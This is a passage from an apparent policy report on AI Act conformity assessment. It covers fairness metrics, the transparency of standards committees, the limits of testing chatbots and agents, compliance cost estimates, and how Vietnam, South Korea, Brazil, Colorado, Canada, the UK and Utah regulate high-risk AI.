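| Would repay | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| Defaulters refused | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Good borrowers refused | 80 (10%) | 90 (10%) | 40 (4.4%) |
| Precision: share of refusals that are correct | 67% | 47% | 67% |

With equal error rates, two-thirds of the refusals in group A are correct, but fewer than half in group B are. To make the precision equal while still catching 80% of defaulters, the software could wrongly refuse only 40 good borrowers in group B, as the last column shows. A good borrower in group A would then be more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group B.

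The conflict follows from a short formula:

odds that a refusal is correct = (defaulters ÷ good borrowers in the group) × (share of defaulters refused ÷ share of good borrowers refused)

For group A, this gives (200 ÷ 800) × (80 ÷ 10) = 2, or two correct refusals for each wrong one. For group B, it gives (100 ÷ 900) × (80 ÷ 10), or about 0.89. If the error rates are equal, the second bracket is the same for both groups. The first bracket differs because the base rates differ, so the precision must also differ, except in extreme cases such as software that never refuses a good borrower.

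More accurate software narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If it refused 95% of defaulters and 2% of good borrowers in both groups, its precision would still be 92% for group A and 84% for group B.

A committee writing a standard on bias therefore has to choose a definition or leave the choice to providers. Equal error rates mean that borrowers who would repay run the same risk of refusal in either group. Equal precision means that a refusal is equally likely to be justified in either group. Both definitions have reasonable arguments behind them, and discrimination law may favour one in a particular case. If the standard leaves the choice open, providers can pick whichever definition suits them, as the company selling the CV-screening tool could have done.

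The standard could at least require providers to report both results, define the groups in advance and explain their choice. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so providers have to estimate the figures in the table. Two providers using different methods could get different results from the same software. The standard could also prevent this by setting a common method, without deciding which kind of fairness matters more.

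### Private committees and public law

CEN and CENELEC, which make these legally consequential choices, are private-law bodies whose income depends partly on copyright. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor their development in detail.

In a second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024, the Court held that an overriding public interest justified disclosure because people must be able to read the law freely.

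The Commission reads this judgment narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose standards whose references are in the Official Journal, so anyone should now be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission on request. But it argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Outsiders can therefore read a rule once it has legal effect, but they may never find out who proposed it or which alternatives the committee rejected.

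Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, open the committees' minutes and working documents, and make consultants name their clients.

The group had earlier tried to count the experts itself, and Euronews (2025) reported its finding that 78 of JTC 21's 143 members, or 55%, represented companies or consultancies, while 9% represented civil society. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. The two results may be closer than they look, because they depend heavily on whether an independent consultant counts as business. Outsiders cannot check this, because the questionnaire's results are on an internal platform and the code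 of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules restrict working documents to the bodies taking part in the work, and that any interested party can comment during the public enquiry. They also pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said this was more than they usually provide. But an issue of that newsletter, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation coordinates, states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details. CEN and CENELEC also said that the public enquiry leads to a formal vote, but the 2025 shortcut allows JTC 21 to skip that vote.

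Civil society groups take part in JTC 21, but national bodies cast the votes. ANEC has experts in all of the committee's working groups, and an organisation for small businesses leads the one responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU pays for some of this participation, including an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC for its work on all kinds of standards. At a January event held by CEN-CENELEC (2026), the trade union confederation pointed out that it did not have 34 experts, one for each national member. It described its right to give an opinion as "nice to have", with "limited teeth".

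The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had properly reviewed their work before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press them for more openness and made several suggestions, which do not bind the Commission or the standards bodies. Her office announced the request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

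The Commission reasonably argues that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI companies, whose engineers know things the committee needs. That is a reason to let those engineers take part, but not to keep their employers secret. Publishing affiliations would cost almost nothing and would not reveal any text that CEN and CENELEC sell. Another country could avoid the argument about sales by publicly funding its standards and publishing the drafts for free. It could also set the most disputed figures, such as fairness thresholds, by regulation after an open consultation rather than in standards.

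### What suppliers of general-purpose AI must disclose

Standards are easiest to apply when one company builds a product for one purpose. Many AI products now run on a general-purpose model that another company trained, and the company that has to show compliance may know little about that model.

Article 25 of the AI Act deals with this in two ways, one of which is the original provider's 2026 duty to help a company that turns its system into a high-risk one. For example, if an exam board set up an office chatbot to mark pupils' essays, the chatbot's original provider would have to give the board technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing.

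The information about failure modes may be the most useful of these, because the board can use it to decide what to test. If the chatbot overrates long essays, the board can take 200 essays that examiners have marked, pad them with repetition and see whether the marks go up.

Many chatbot companies will probably avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses, since they lose little by doing so. An exam board that ignored the exclusion would still be responsible for its essay marker, but would have no right to the information needed to test it.

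Article 25 also covers companies that supply a model or other component for a high-risk system. The 2024 Act requires the supplier and the provider to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. But a large model developer can offer the same standard contract to thousands of customers, and a small company selling essay-marking software has little power to ask for more. The Act also protects the supplier's trade secrets, so the supplier and the provider may disagree about what help is "necessary".

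Standards could reduce these disputes by specifying what a supplier should hand over. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. It refers companies to a code of practice for model developers, but the European Parliamentary Research Service points out that the code creates no presumption of conformity.

### Whether a test before sale predicts open-ended use

A test on a sample can predict how a system will perform on similar cases. Suppose the exam board tests its essay marker on 3,000 randomly chosen essays and finds no serious errors. It can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. If the system marks 600,000 essays a year, the board knows it could be accepting up to about 600 serious errors.

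That estimate assumes that next year's essays resemble this year's. They may not, because teachers will soon learn what the software rewards and coach their pupils accordingly. The board can deal with this by having examiners re-mark a random sample every year.

An ordinary office chatbot has no comparable set of cases to sample. People ask it to plan holidays, summarise contracts and explain medical test results. A score on 3,000 sample questions is evidence of how it handles similar questions, but much weaker evidence of how it handles a use nobody anticipated. A provider that did not consistently exclude high-risk uses would have to test its chatbot for hiring, credit, education, policing and more, each with its own data and error measures, and few would try.

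Agents are even harder to test, because each action they take affects the next. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to collect a claimant's records, calculate the payment and draft a decision. If the work takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get all 20 right on about 82% of claims. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never notices and corrects them, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Testing single steps would still overstate the agent's reliability, so the office needs to test whole claims.

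A tester cannot try an AI agent on every possible claim. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of eight steps has 100 million possible sequences of actions. A tester might try a few thousand of these and miss a rare one that deletes a claimant's file.

Testing what an agent can do is often easier than predicting what it will do. If the agent's account has no permission to delete files or stop payments, a tester can confirm this by checking the access rights and trying to get around them. The result holds even for claims nobody has thought of, as long as the access controls work and nobody changes them. The planned standards on logging, human oversight and cybersecurity could support such checks, although no European draft on the Luxembourg list mentions agents or generative AI in its title.

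An agent with limited permissions could still miscalculate a payment and write a convincing letter to go with it. An official who reads 60 such letters a day may approve them all. To catch such errors, the office could start with 500 claims, have staff calculate each payment independently, and give the agent more work only if its error rate stayed below a limit set in advance. The AI Act allows this staged introduction but does not require it. A country writing its own rules for agents could make it a condition of sale and require the results of each stage to go into the technical file.

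## What compliance costs and what it buys

Published estimates of the cost of compliance for one high-risk system range from €10,000 to €400,000. Much of the difference depends on whether the estimate includes a quality management system. Many established manufacturers already have one, but a young software company may not.

### Where the figures come from

Most of the figures go back to a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, led for the Commission when the law was still an outline. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) took an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated that meeting five planned requirements (on data, records, information for users, human oversight and accuracy) would cost €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.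 They expected the extra cost to fall to €18,629 by 2025 because companies would do some of this work anyway. They call the labour part of the cost annual but compare the total with the one-off cost of development, so it is unclear how much of the total recurs.

Proving compliance costs extra. For a company with 100 employees, one product and no quality system, their figures break down as follows.

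| | Once per company | Once per system | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the quality system, training staff, writing it up | €84,900–164,900 | | |
| Information-security system | €30,000 | | |
| Outside audits of both systems | €65,100–97,650 | | €9,000 |
| Writing the product's file | | €10,000–30,000 | |
| Notified body's review of the file | | €3,000–7,500 | |
| An employee to maintain the quality system | | | €62,400 |
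| Total | €180,000–292,550 | €13,000–37,500 | €71,400 |

Most of these numbers come from Koen Cobbaert, an expert at Philips, who described a small company launching a medical device. Six of the eleven people who answered a workshop survey considered them the most realistic available. Renda and colleagues valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the workshop's experts thought was too low for AI specialists. Renda and colleagues also left out legal advice and the income a company loses while it waits for a certificate, a wait that can last over a year for medical devices.

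The table assumes a notified body does the assessment. The company selling the CV-screening tool assesses itself, so it doesn't have to pay for the outside audits and the review. Using the same figures, it would pay about €125,000 to €225,000 at the start and €62,400 a year. If it could upgrade an existing quality system, the initial cost would fall to between €50,000 and €70,000.

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment gave a much lower estimate, with a maximum of €10,000 per company, according to Niestadt. Commission staff explained in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that they had left out quality management costs because most companies making AI systems already had quality management in place, and including them would be "misleading". This reasoning is fair for a maker of X-ray equipment, but for a start-up the estimate leaves out the largest expense.

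The €400,000 figure comes from the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the Center probably just added the highest initial cost, €330,000, to a year's maintenance. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, warned that the cost would cut an average small firm's profit by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. That could be true in the first year. In later years, the €71,400 maintenance cost would take about 7% of the same profit, still a lot for one product.

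Estimates for the whole EU differ even more. The Center expected the Act to cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected that the Center had applied the 17% to all AI spending, although only about a tenth of systems were likely to be high-risk. Renda and colleagues had estimated €347 million to €726 million for 2025, or up to about €1.5 billion if an outside body examined every high-risk system. The Commission estimated €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. All the lower estimates depend on the share of systems that turn out to be high-risk, which nobody knows yet.

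Trade reports also attribute to the Commission a cost range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. The Commission's 2025 cost estimates for the AI Act do not include this range, and nobody can compare it with the other figures without knowing what it covers.

### The savings claimed for the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the proposed amendments to the AI Act would save up to €433 million a year. More than half of that came from dropping companies' duty to train their staff in AI, but legislators then kept the duty in a weaker form. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a saving of €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of digital laws.

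For high-risk systems, the main saving, €68 million to €204 million a year, came from delaying the duties until standards were ready. The Commission had asked companies that had pledged to comply early how much more compliance would cost without standards, and calculated an average increase of 34%. That average is correct only if the 40% who gave no figure expected no increase. Among those who gave one, the average was nearer 57%. The percentages also suggest that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question.

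Another estimate appears to contain a mistake. The Commission expected simpler documentation to save 1,250 small mid-caps €2,000 each, or €2.5 million a year. But it also assumed that the EU has 38,000 such companies, that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it and that a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems. Those assumptions give about 520 companies and a saving of roughly €1 million a year.

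### One system or twenty

An invented example shows why quality management is a heavier burden for small firms. A small firm with a turnover of €5 million sells one high-risk AI system, and a large firm with €500 million sells twenty. Both assess their own systems, and neither has a quality management system yet. The small firm spends €100,000 to set one up and €60,000 a year to maintain it. The large firm spends €300,000 and then €240,000 a year because it has more departments. Each AI system also needs €30,000 of testing and documentation at the start and €10,000 of updates a year.

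| Cost over five years | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system | €400,000 | €1,500,000 |
| Testing and documentation | €80,000 | €1,600,000 |
| Total | €480,000 | €3,100,000 |
| Total per system | €480,000 | €155,000 |
| Share of turnover | 1.9% | 0.12% |

Testing and documentation cost €80,000 per system at both firms. Quality management adds €400,000 to the cost of the small firm's only system, but €75,000 to the cost of each of the large firm's. If the small firm could launch a second system without spending more on quality management, its cost per system would fall from €480,000 to €280,000.

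Renda and colleagues found a similar pattern when they assumed that about half of most costs don't depend on a company's size. A company with half the staff would have first-year costs only about a fifth lower. Some interviewees said they might avoid regulated AI altogether. Workshop participants suggested letting small firms share quality systems, or subsidising their tests as Singapore does. Either would reduce the cost without removing a safeguard, and a government copying the Act could try both.

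### What the 2026 reliefs change

The simplified documentation form was originally for small and medium-sized firms, and the European Parliament and Council extended it to small mid-caps. A firm that wants to simplify its file must use the Commission's form, and notified bodies must accept it. The form must still include every item in Annex IV. If the form saved the small firm in the example a quarter of its initial €30,000, the total would fall by less than 2%.

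Simplified quality management could save far more. The 2024 Act allowed it only for firms with fewer than ten employees, but now all small and medium-sized firms can use it unless they have partner or linked companies. A start-up with a large corporate shareholder may therefore not qualify. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts of the quality system a firm can simplify. If these simplifications halved the system's cost, the small firm would save €200,000. The Commission expected the wider eligibility to help about 7,000 more companies but did not estimate their savings.

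Small mid-caps do not get this relief, although they may scale their quality systems to their size. The lower ceilings on fines also apply to them, but these do not reduce the cost of compliance.

The new Article 2(13) helps companies of any size, but only those whose AI is part of a regulated product. It lets the Commission limit specific duties, including those on risk management, data and quality systems, where product law protects people at least as well. For example, if medical-device law already required an equally strict quality system, the maker of the X-ray software might not have to meet Article 17 separately. The CV company does not benefit, because no product law covers its tool.

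The article forbids any reduction in the Act's overall level of protection, so the Commission should keep a duty to check X-ray software for unequal accuracy between ethnic groups unless device law has a similar one. A manufacturer might argue that equal protection of safety is enough, because the article requires product law to give equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights".

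Niestadt reports that the consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about extending the reliefs to small mid-caps. Risk does not shrink with company size, since an applicant rejected by a biased tool is no better off if the seller has only 12 employees. The European Commission replies in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that the amendments do not affect the substantive requirements. The final law also requires smaller providers to keep the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance.

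This reply is convincing about the tests, which a small firm's tool must still pass, but less convincing about the evidence, because an inspector relies on the file and the company's records to judge whether the tests were any good. The Commission could safely let small firms merge overlapping procedures, but it should not let them leave out failed tests or the name of the person who can block a release. Another country could instead base the relief on the number of people affected. A firm whose tool screens 500 applicants a year would get the short form, while a firm whose tool screens 500,000 would not, however few people it employs.

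### Benefits measured and benefits assumed

The Commission predicted in its 2021 impact assessment that there would be less unintentional discrimination, fewer deaths and injuries from AI in products, and more trust in AI, which would lead more people to use it. The 2025 working document repeats these as expectations, without estimating how many people would benefit. Nobody can measure how much harm the high-risk duties prevent until they apply.

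The same document acknowledges that postponing the duties could delay the benefits for fundamental rights. Officials estimated in euros how much companies would save, but gave no figure for what other people might lose during the delay. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of the amendments, on the grounds that they were technical.

Among the comparable schemes, the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat provides the best measurement of harm prevented, because the researchers measured the pollution itself. But it tested incentives for outside auditors, so it is weak evidence of what files that companies write about themselves achieve. Researchers studying New York's hiring law counted published audits and notices, which cannot show whether employers treated applicants more fairly.

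The possible benefit of compliance is easy to calculate for the CV tool. Suppose the small firm sells the tool, which screens 50,000 applicants a year, half of them women. Correcting the fault found in the March test raised the share of female applicants shortlisted from 21% to 25% and lowered the share of male applicants shortlisted from 30% to 28%. Over five years, about 5,000 more women and 2,500 fewer men would be shortlisted, at a compliance cost of €96 per additional woman.

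Whether that is worth €480,000 depends on how much one values removing an unfair penalty for career breaks. But the test and the retraining produced the whole benefit, and testing is a small part of the compliance cost. The quality system may have made the company run the test, or the company might have run it anyway. If most companies would have run the test without the Act, the Act achieves much less than this calculation suggests.

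### What a study from December 2027 would need to record

Researchers who want to measure the Act's effect on Annex III systems need results from well before the 2 December 2027 deadline, because companies that prepare early will already have improved their products by then. The Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029, and without earlier results it will have little to compare its findings with.

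A study of hiring tools would need to record, before and after that date:

- how each tool scores the same set of CVs, including pairs that differ only in a career break or a foreign qualification;
- which faults companies found, when they found them, and whether they corrected them before sale;
- what companies spent on testing, documentation, quality management and outside fees, separately;
- which tools companies withdrew or decided not to launch, and how the withdrawn tools had scored.

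The last item matters because the average tool would look fairer if the worst ones left the market. That would be a real benefit, but good tools from small firms might disappear too.

Hiring tools may also improve because the models behind them do, so the study needs a comparison group. Researchers could use older tools that are exempt from the duties because their design has not changed, but companies decide which tools to leave unchanged. They could also use tools sold only outside the EU, though these are subject to different laws and have different customers. Researchers could use both groups and trust the result more if the two comparisons agreed.

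The study would also have to be fairly large. If 30% of tools failed a fixed fairness test before the duties applied and 20% failed afterwards, researchers would need about 290 different tools in each round for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Testing the same tools twice would reduce that number, but Europe may still not have enough separate hiring tools. In that case, researchers would have to include tools for credit scoring or education, with a suitable test for each.

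## What other governments have copied, changed or rejected

The first evidence on how conformity assessment works for AI may come from outside Europe. Vietnam has adopted the procedure for high-risk systems. Its earliest deadline for systems already in use is 1 March 2027, nine months before the EU's. Other governments have taken much less from the AI Act, and Colorado replaced a related law before that law took effect.

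The table compares laws and bills on high-risk AI, along with the United Kingdom's plan, which involves no such law.

| Law and status in late 2026 | Who assesses | When | What they must document | Who sees it | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Provider, or a notified body for some systems | Before sale | Technical file, quality system, logs | Authorities; the public sees a short entry | Correction, withdrawal, fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
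| Vietnam; in force | Provider for 40 kinds of system, outside body for 6 | Before use, then periodic inspections | Classification and technical dossiers, logs | Ministry; the public sees assessment results | Suspension, recall, penalties set by decree |
| South Korea; in force | Company | Classification before release, other duties during use | Risk plan, explanations, oversight, safety records | Ministry; the public sees a summary | Corrective order, then a fine up to 30 million won |
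| Brazil; bill pending | Developer or user of the system | On entering the market | Impact assessment | Sector regulator, in cases set by later rules | Fines up to 50 million reais per breach |
| Colorado, 2024 act; replaced | Deployer | Every year | Risk policy, impact assessment | Attorney general on request | Consumer-protection penalties |
| Colorado, 2026 act; starts in January 2027 | No formal assessment | Notice and human review around each decision | Records of use | Consumers receive notices | Consumer-protection penalties |
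| Canada; bill lapsed in January 2025 | Company, or an outside auditor if the minister suspected a breach | Before and during use | Risk measures | Minister; the public sees a description | Fines up to C$10 million or 3% of revenue |
| United Kingdom; voluntary plan | Anyone a company hires | Any time | Whatever the contract requires | The client | Whatever the contract provides |

### Vietnam's version of conformity assessment

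Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. A summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026), traces many of the law's concepts to the AI Act. The state news agency's report, VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*, also likens the law's support for the AI industry to Japan's.

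*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), the government's English translation, shows clear European influence. A provider classifies its own system and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology if the risk is medium or high. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before anyone uses it, and another after any significant change. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep a technical dossier and logs, and make sure people can intervene.

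Unlike the European law, Vietnam's has no separate requirement for accuracy and no equivalent of the quality management system, which was the largest expense for a small firm in Europe. Vietnam's procedure should therefore be cheaper, but a company could pass it without any internal rule against releasing an untested version.

The office of Vietnam's prime minister decided in June 2026 which systems count as high-risk. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a translation by a legal database, lists 46 kinds of system and gives the assessment route for each. Providers may assess 40 of them themselves, while the other six need a certificate from a registered or recognised body. Four of the six concern ethnic and religious affairs, including software that stops people's benefits on suspicion of fraud. The other two are robots that treat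 patients without a clinician confirming each adjustment, and large-scale biometric identification for certain civil cases.

Vietnam's list is much narrower than Europe's in some fields. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) shows that 31 of the 46 entries are in transport and none covers hiring. Neither the CV-screening tool from the earlier examples nor the software that marks tumours on X-rays would be high-risk in Vietnam. The face-recognition system for football stadiums might be high-risk if a stadium is "major public infrastructure" and no officer checks the system's face matches, but its provider could then assess it alone.

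Most entries on Vietnam's high-risk list apply only when a system acts without human approval. Credit-scoring software, for example, is high-risk only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer approves the loan independently and the loan reaches a threshold set by the central bank. A bank could have an officer click "approve" on every loan and argue that the entry no longer applied. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights heard about this kind of routine approval in interviews in Europe. A country that copies Vietnam's approach could require evidence that officers sometimes overrule the software.

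One of the six systems that need a certificate in Vietnam classifies people by ethnicity, belief or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures to them. The AI Act bans some systems of this kind, including those that infer a person's race or religion from biometric data such as a photograph of their face. In Vietnam, an assessor could confirm that such a system was well documented and properly supervised, and officials could then use it. Conformity assessment checks how well a company has built a system, so legislators have to decide separately whether anyone should be allowed to use it.

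The Vietnamese law is stricter than the AI Act in other ways. It requires periodic inspections of high-risk systems and provides for publication of assessment results and penalties. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must normally compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from the provider. Deployers such as hospitals and banks therefore have good reason to ask for test results before they buy a system.

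How well this works will depend on rules the government was still writing in mid-2026. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) reported in June that the online notification portal had not opened and that guidance on carrying out assessments was still pending. Once the portal opens, it will automatically issue an identification code to any provider that declares its system's classification. Buyers may mistake the code for official approval, as they do with the CE mark.

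Vietnam's list took effect on 15 August 2026. Providers of listed systems already in use have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Researchers who want a before-and-after comparison would need to start testing Vietnamese systems now.

### South Korea's duties without a conformity assessment

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as following the EU and Colorado acts, but South Korean lawmakers borrowed the idea of a high-risk category and left out the conformity assessment.

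The act calls such systems "high-impact". The areas it covers include hiring and student assessment, according to the translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The CV tool's seller would have to check in advance whether the tool was high-impact, and could ask the science ministry to confirm. It would then need a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results, human oversight and records of its safety measures.

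The act does not require a company to demonstrate conformity before selling the tool. It only asks companies to try to obtain certification and to assess the effects on people's rights. Public bodies must favour products that have gone through these steps, which gives companies that want government customers a commercial reason to complete them. This encourages assessment at little cost, but it has little effect on a company that sells only to private employers.

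South Korea's maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and a company that neglects its risk plan would normally receive a corrective order first. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration still advises American companies to check their compliance before launch. Large companies may follow that advice to protect their reputations, despite the small fines.

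### Brazil's stalled bill

Brazil's bill relies on an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines a system's effects on fundamental rights and the measures to reduce harm. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) analyses the version that a Senate committee approved on 5 December 2024. Zanatta and Rielli's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, had helped to draft the original text and supported the bill.

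Under that version, a company may first carry out a simplified self-assessment to classify its system. If the system is high-risk, as recruitment tools are, the developer or the organisation using it must complete the impact assessment. Companies can choose their own method as long as they cover risks, benefits and mitigation. Later rules would specify when they must share the result with a regulator.

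The bill would give people affected by high-risk systems more rights than the AI Act does. They could demand an explanation, contest a decision and ask a person to review it. A rejected applicant could challenge the CV tool even if its developer's impact assessment was poor. But the applicant would first have to know that an employer had used the tool, and companies could withhold trade secrets from the explanation.

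During the negotiations, the senator in charge removed rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in writing the impact reports, after requests from the national industry confederation. A union might have pointed out problems that an engineer could easily miss, such as warehouse staff skipping breaks when software scores their speed.

Brazil's Senate passed the AI bill on 10 December 2024. The lower house planned to vote in May 2026, but *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm TozziniFreire, describes repeated delays and attributes them to political deadlock, disputed provisions and the election calendar. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026)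 reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November.

The prospects for Brazil's AI bill are probably getting worse. Fleck and Martins (2026) expect any technology regulation to be very hard to pass once a new Congress with a far-right majority takes office in February 2027, though their article, *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?*, is about a different bill.

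Meanwhile, Brazilian regulators are acting one industry at a time. The Federal Council of Medicine's binding rules, in force since August 2026, leave the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to a doctor and forbid AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly. Medical institutions that develop or buy AI must also set up internal procedures to check its safety and quality. Companies that sell hiring tools have no equivalent rules yet because the general law is still pending.

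### Colorado's repeal and Canada's lapsed bill

Colorado's 2024 act put most of the work on deployers. An employer using a CV tool would have had to run a risk-management programme, complete a yearly impact assessment and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company that followed the act's requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. This resembled the EU's presumption of conformity, but it rested on the act's own duties rather than on unfinished technical standards.

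Legislators postponed the start of the Colorado AI Act from February to June 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

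The new law drops the impact assessments. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that it also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarizes the remaining requirements as mostly notice, record-keeping and human review.

Human review can correct an obvious mistake, such as when a tool misreads the dates on a nurse's CV. It is much worse at finding bias. A reviewer who looks at one rejected woman with a career break may find her score reasonable, because other candidates had more recent experience. Engineers found the ratio of 0.70 in the CV company's March test only by comparing thousands of applicants. Colorado's new act doesn't require anyone to run that comparison, although other laws against discrimination still apply there.

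The repeal is weak evidence against impact assessments, because no company had to complete one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to fears of overregulation and cites the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws. Goodwin also mentions the political agreement in May 2026 to delay the EU's rules. European legislators wanted more time to prepare, but their delay also helped the case for weaker rules in Colorado.

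Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It would have required companies to determine whether their systems were high-impact, manage the risks and publish a plain-language description. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so legislators debated the bill without knowing exactly which systems it would cover.

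One of its provisions would suit a country with few qualified assessors. If the minister had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, they could order the company to audit itself or to hire an independent auditor at its own expense. This would reserve outside auditors for suspected breaches, but it would miss any fault that produced no complaint, and the company could apparently still choose its auditor.

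Canada's federal government already applies similar rules to its own systems. A directive that predates the bill requires departments to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they use automated decision-making. For higher-impact systems, departments must also get a review from outside experts and publish at least a summary of it. The government could start without a new regulator because the directive binds only its own departments.

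### The United Kingdom's market in assurance

The UK has no general law on high-risk AI. In September 2025, the government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, its term for services that test, audit or certify AI. It wants to build a market of trustworthy assessors that companies hire voluntarily.

The roadmap's main proposal is to create a profession of assessors. A group of professional and standards bodies would write a code of ethics and define the skills required, and this could later lead to certification of individuals. The government considered it too early to accredit assurance firms because there were no settled standards to accredit them against. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

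In Britain, unlike in the EU, assessors can gain experience with hospitals and banks before any law depends on their assessments. The government acknowledged that assessors often struggle to get the information they need about a system.

The weakness is that a voluntary market will probably produce the most assurance where buyers already worry about failure. A hospital may pay for an independent test of X-ray software because a missed tumour could harm its patients and its reputation. An employer has less reason to pay for a bias test of its CV tool, since rejected applicants bear most of the harm and the employer would have to deal with any problem the test found. A government could later make assurance a legal duty and draw assessors from the profession this market creates, but the roadmap does not include that duty.

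### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah, by contrast, checks a system's decisions as they happen. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

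If the system makes a certain serious error for one patient in 200, and a physician always recognises it, there is a 39% chance that it will appear among the first 100 patients and a 92% chance that it will appear among the first 500. If the error affects only one patient in 2,000, the chance of seeing it by the 500th patient is 22%, so the weekly sample is an important part of the design.

Reviewing individual cases works reasonably well for prescriptions because a physician can often see from one patient's record that a treatment is wrong. It would work less well for the CV tool, because its bias appears only in totals across many applicants. For hiring, a regulator could keep the staged introduction but replace the individual review with a test on the first 2,000 applicants. It could then stop the tool if the shortlisting ratio fell below a limit set in advance.

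The two approaches can also be combined. A conformity assessment could check the acne system's security and instructions before the first patient, and the staged review could then test how it behaves with real patients. Doing both for hundreds of products would be expensive, so a state would have to reserve the combination for systems where mistakes are serious and reviewers can recognise them.

### Rules for the most capable models

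Several governments have separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These rules concern dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with building weapons, and mostly rely on documents the developers write themselves.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What developers must do | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Not required, but developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators |
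| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, and send the results to the ministry | Not required |
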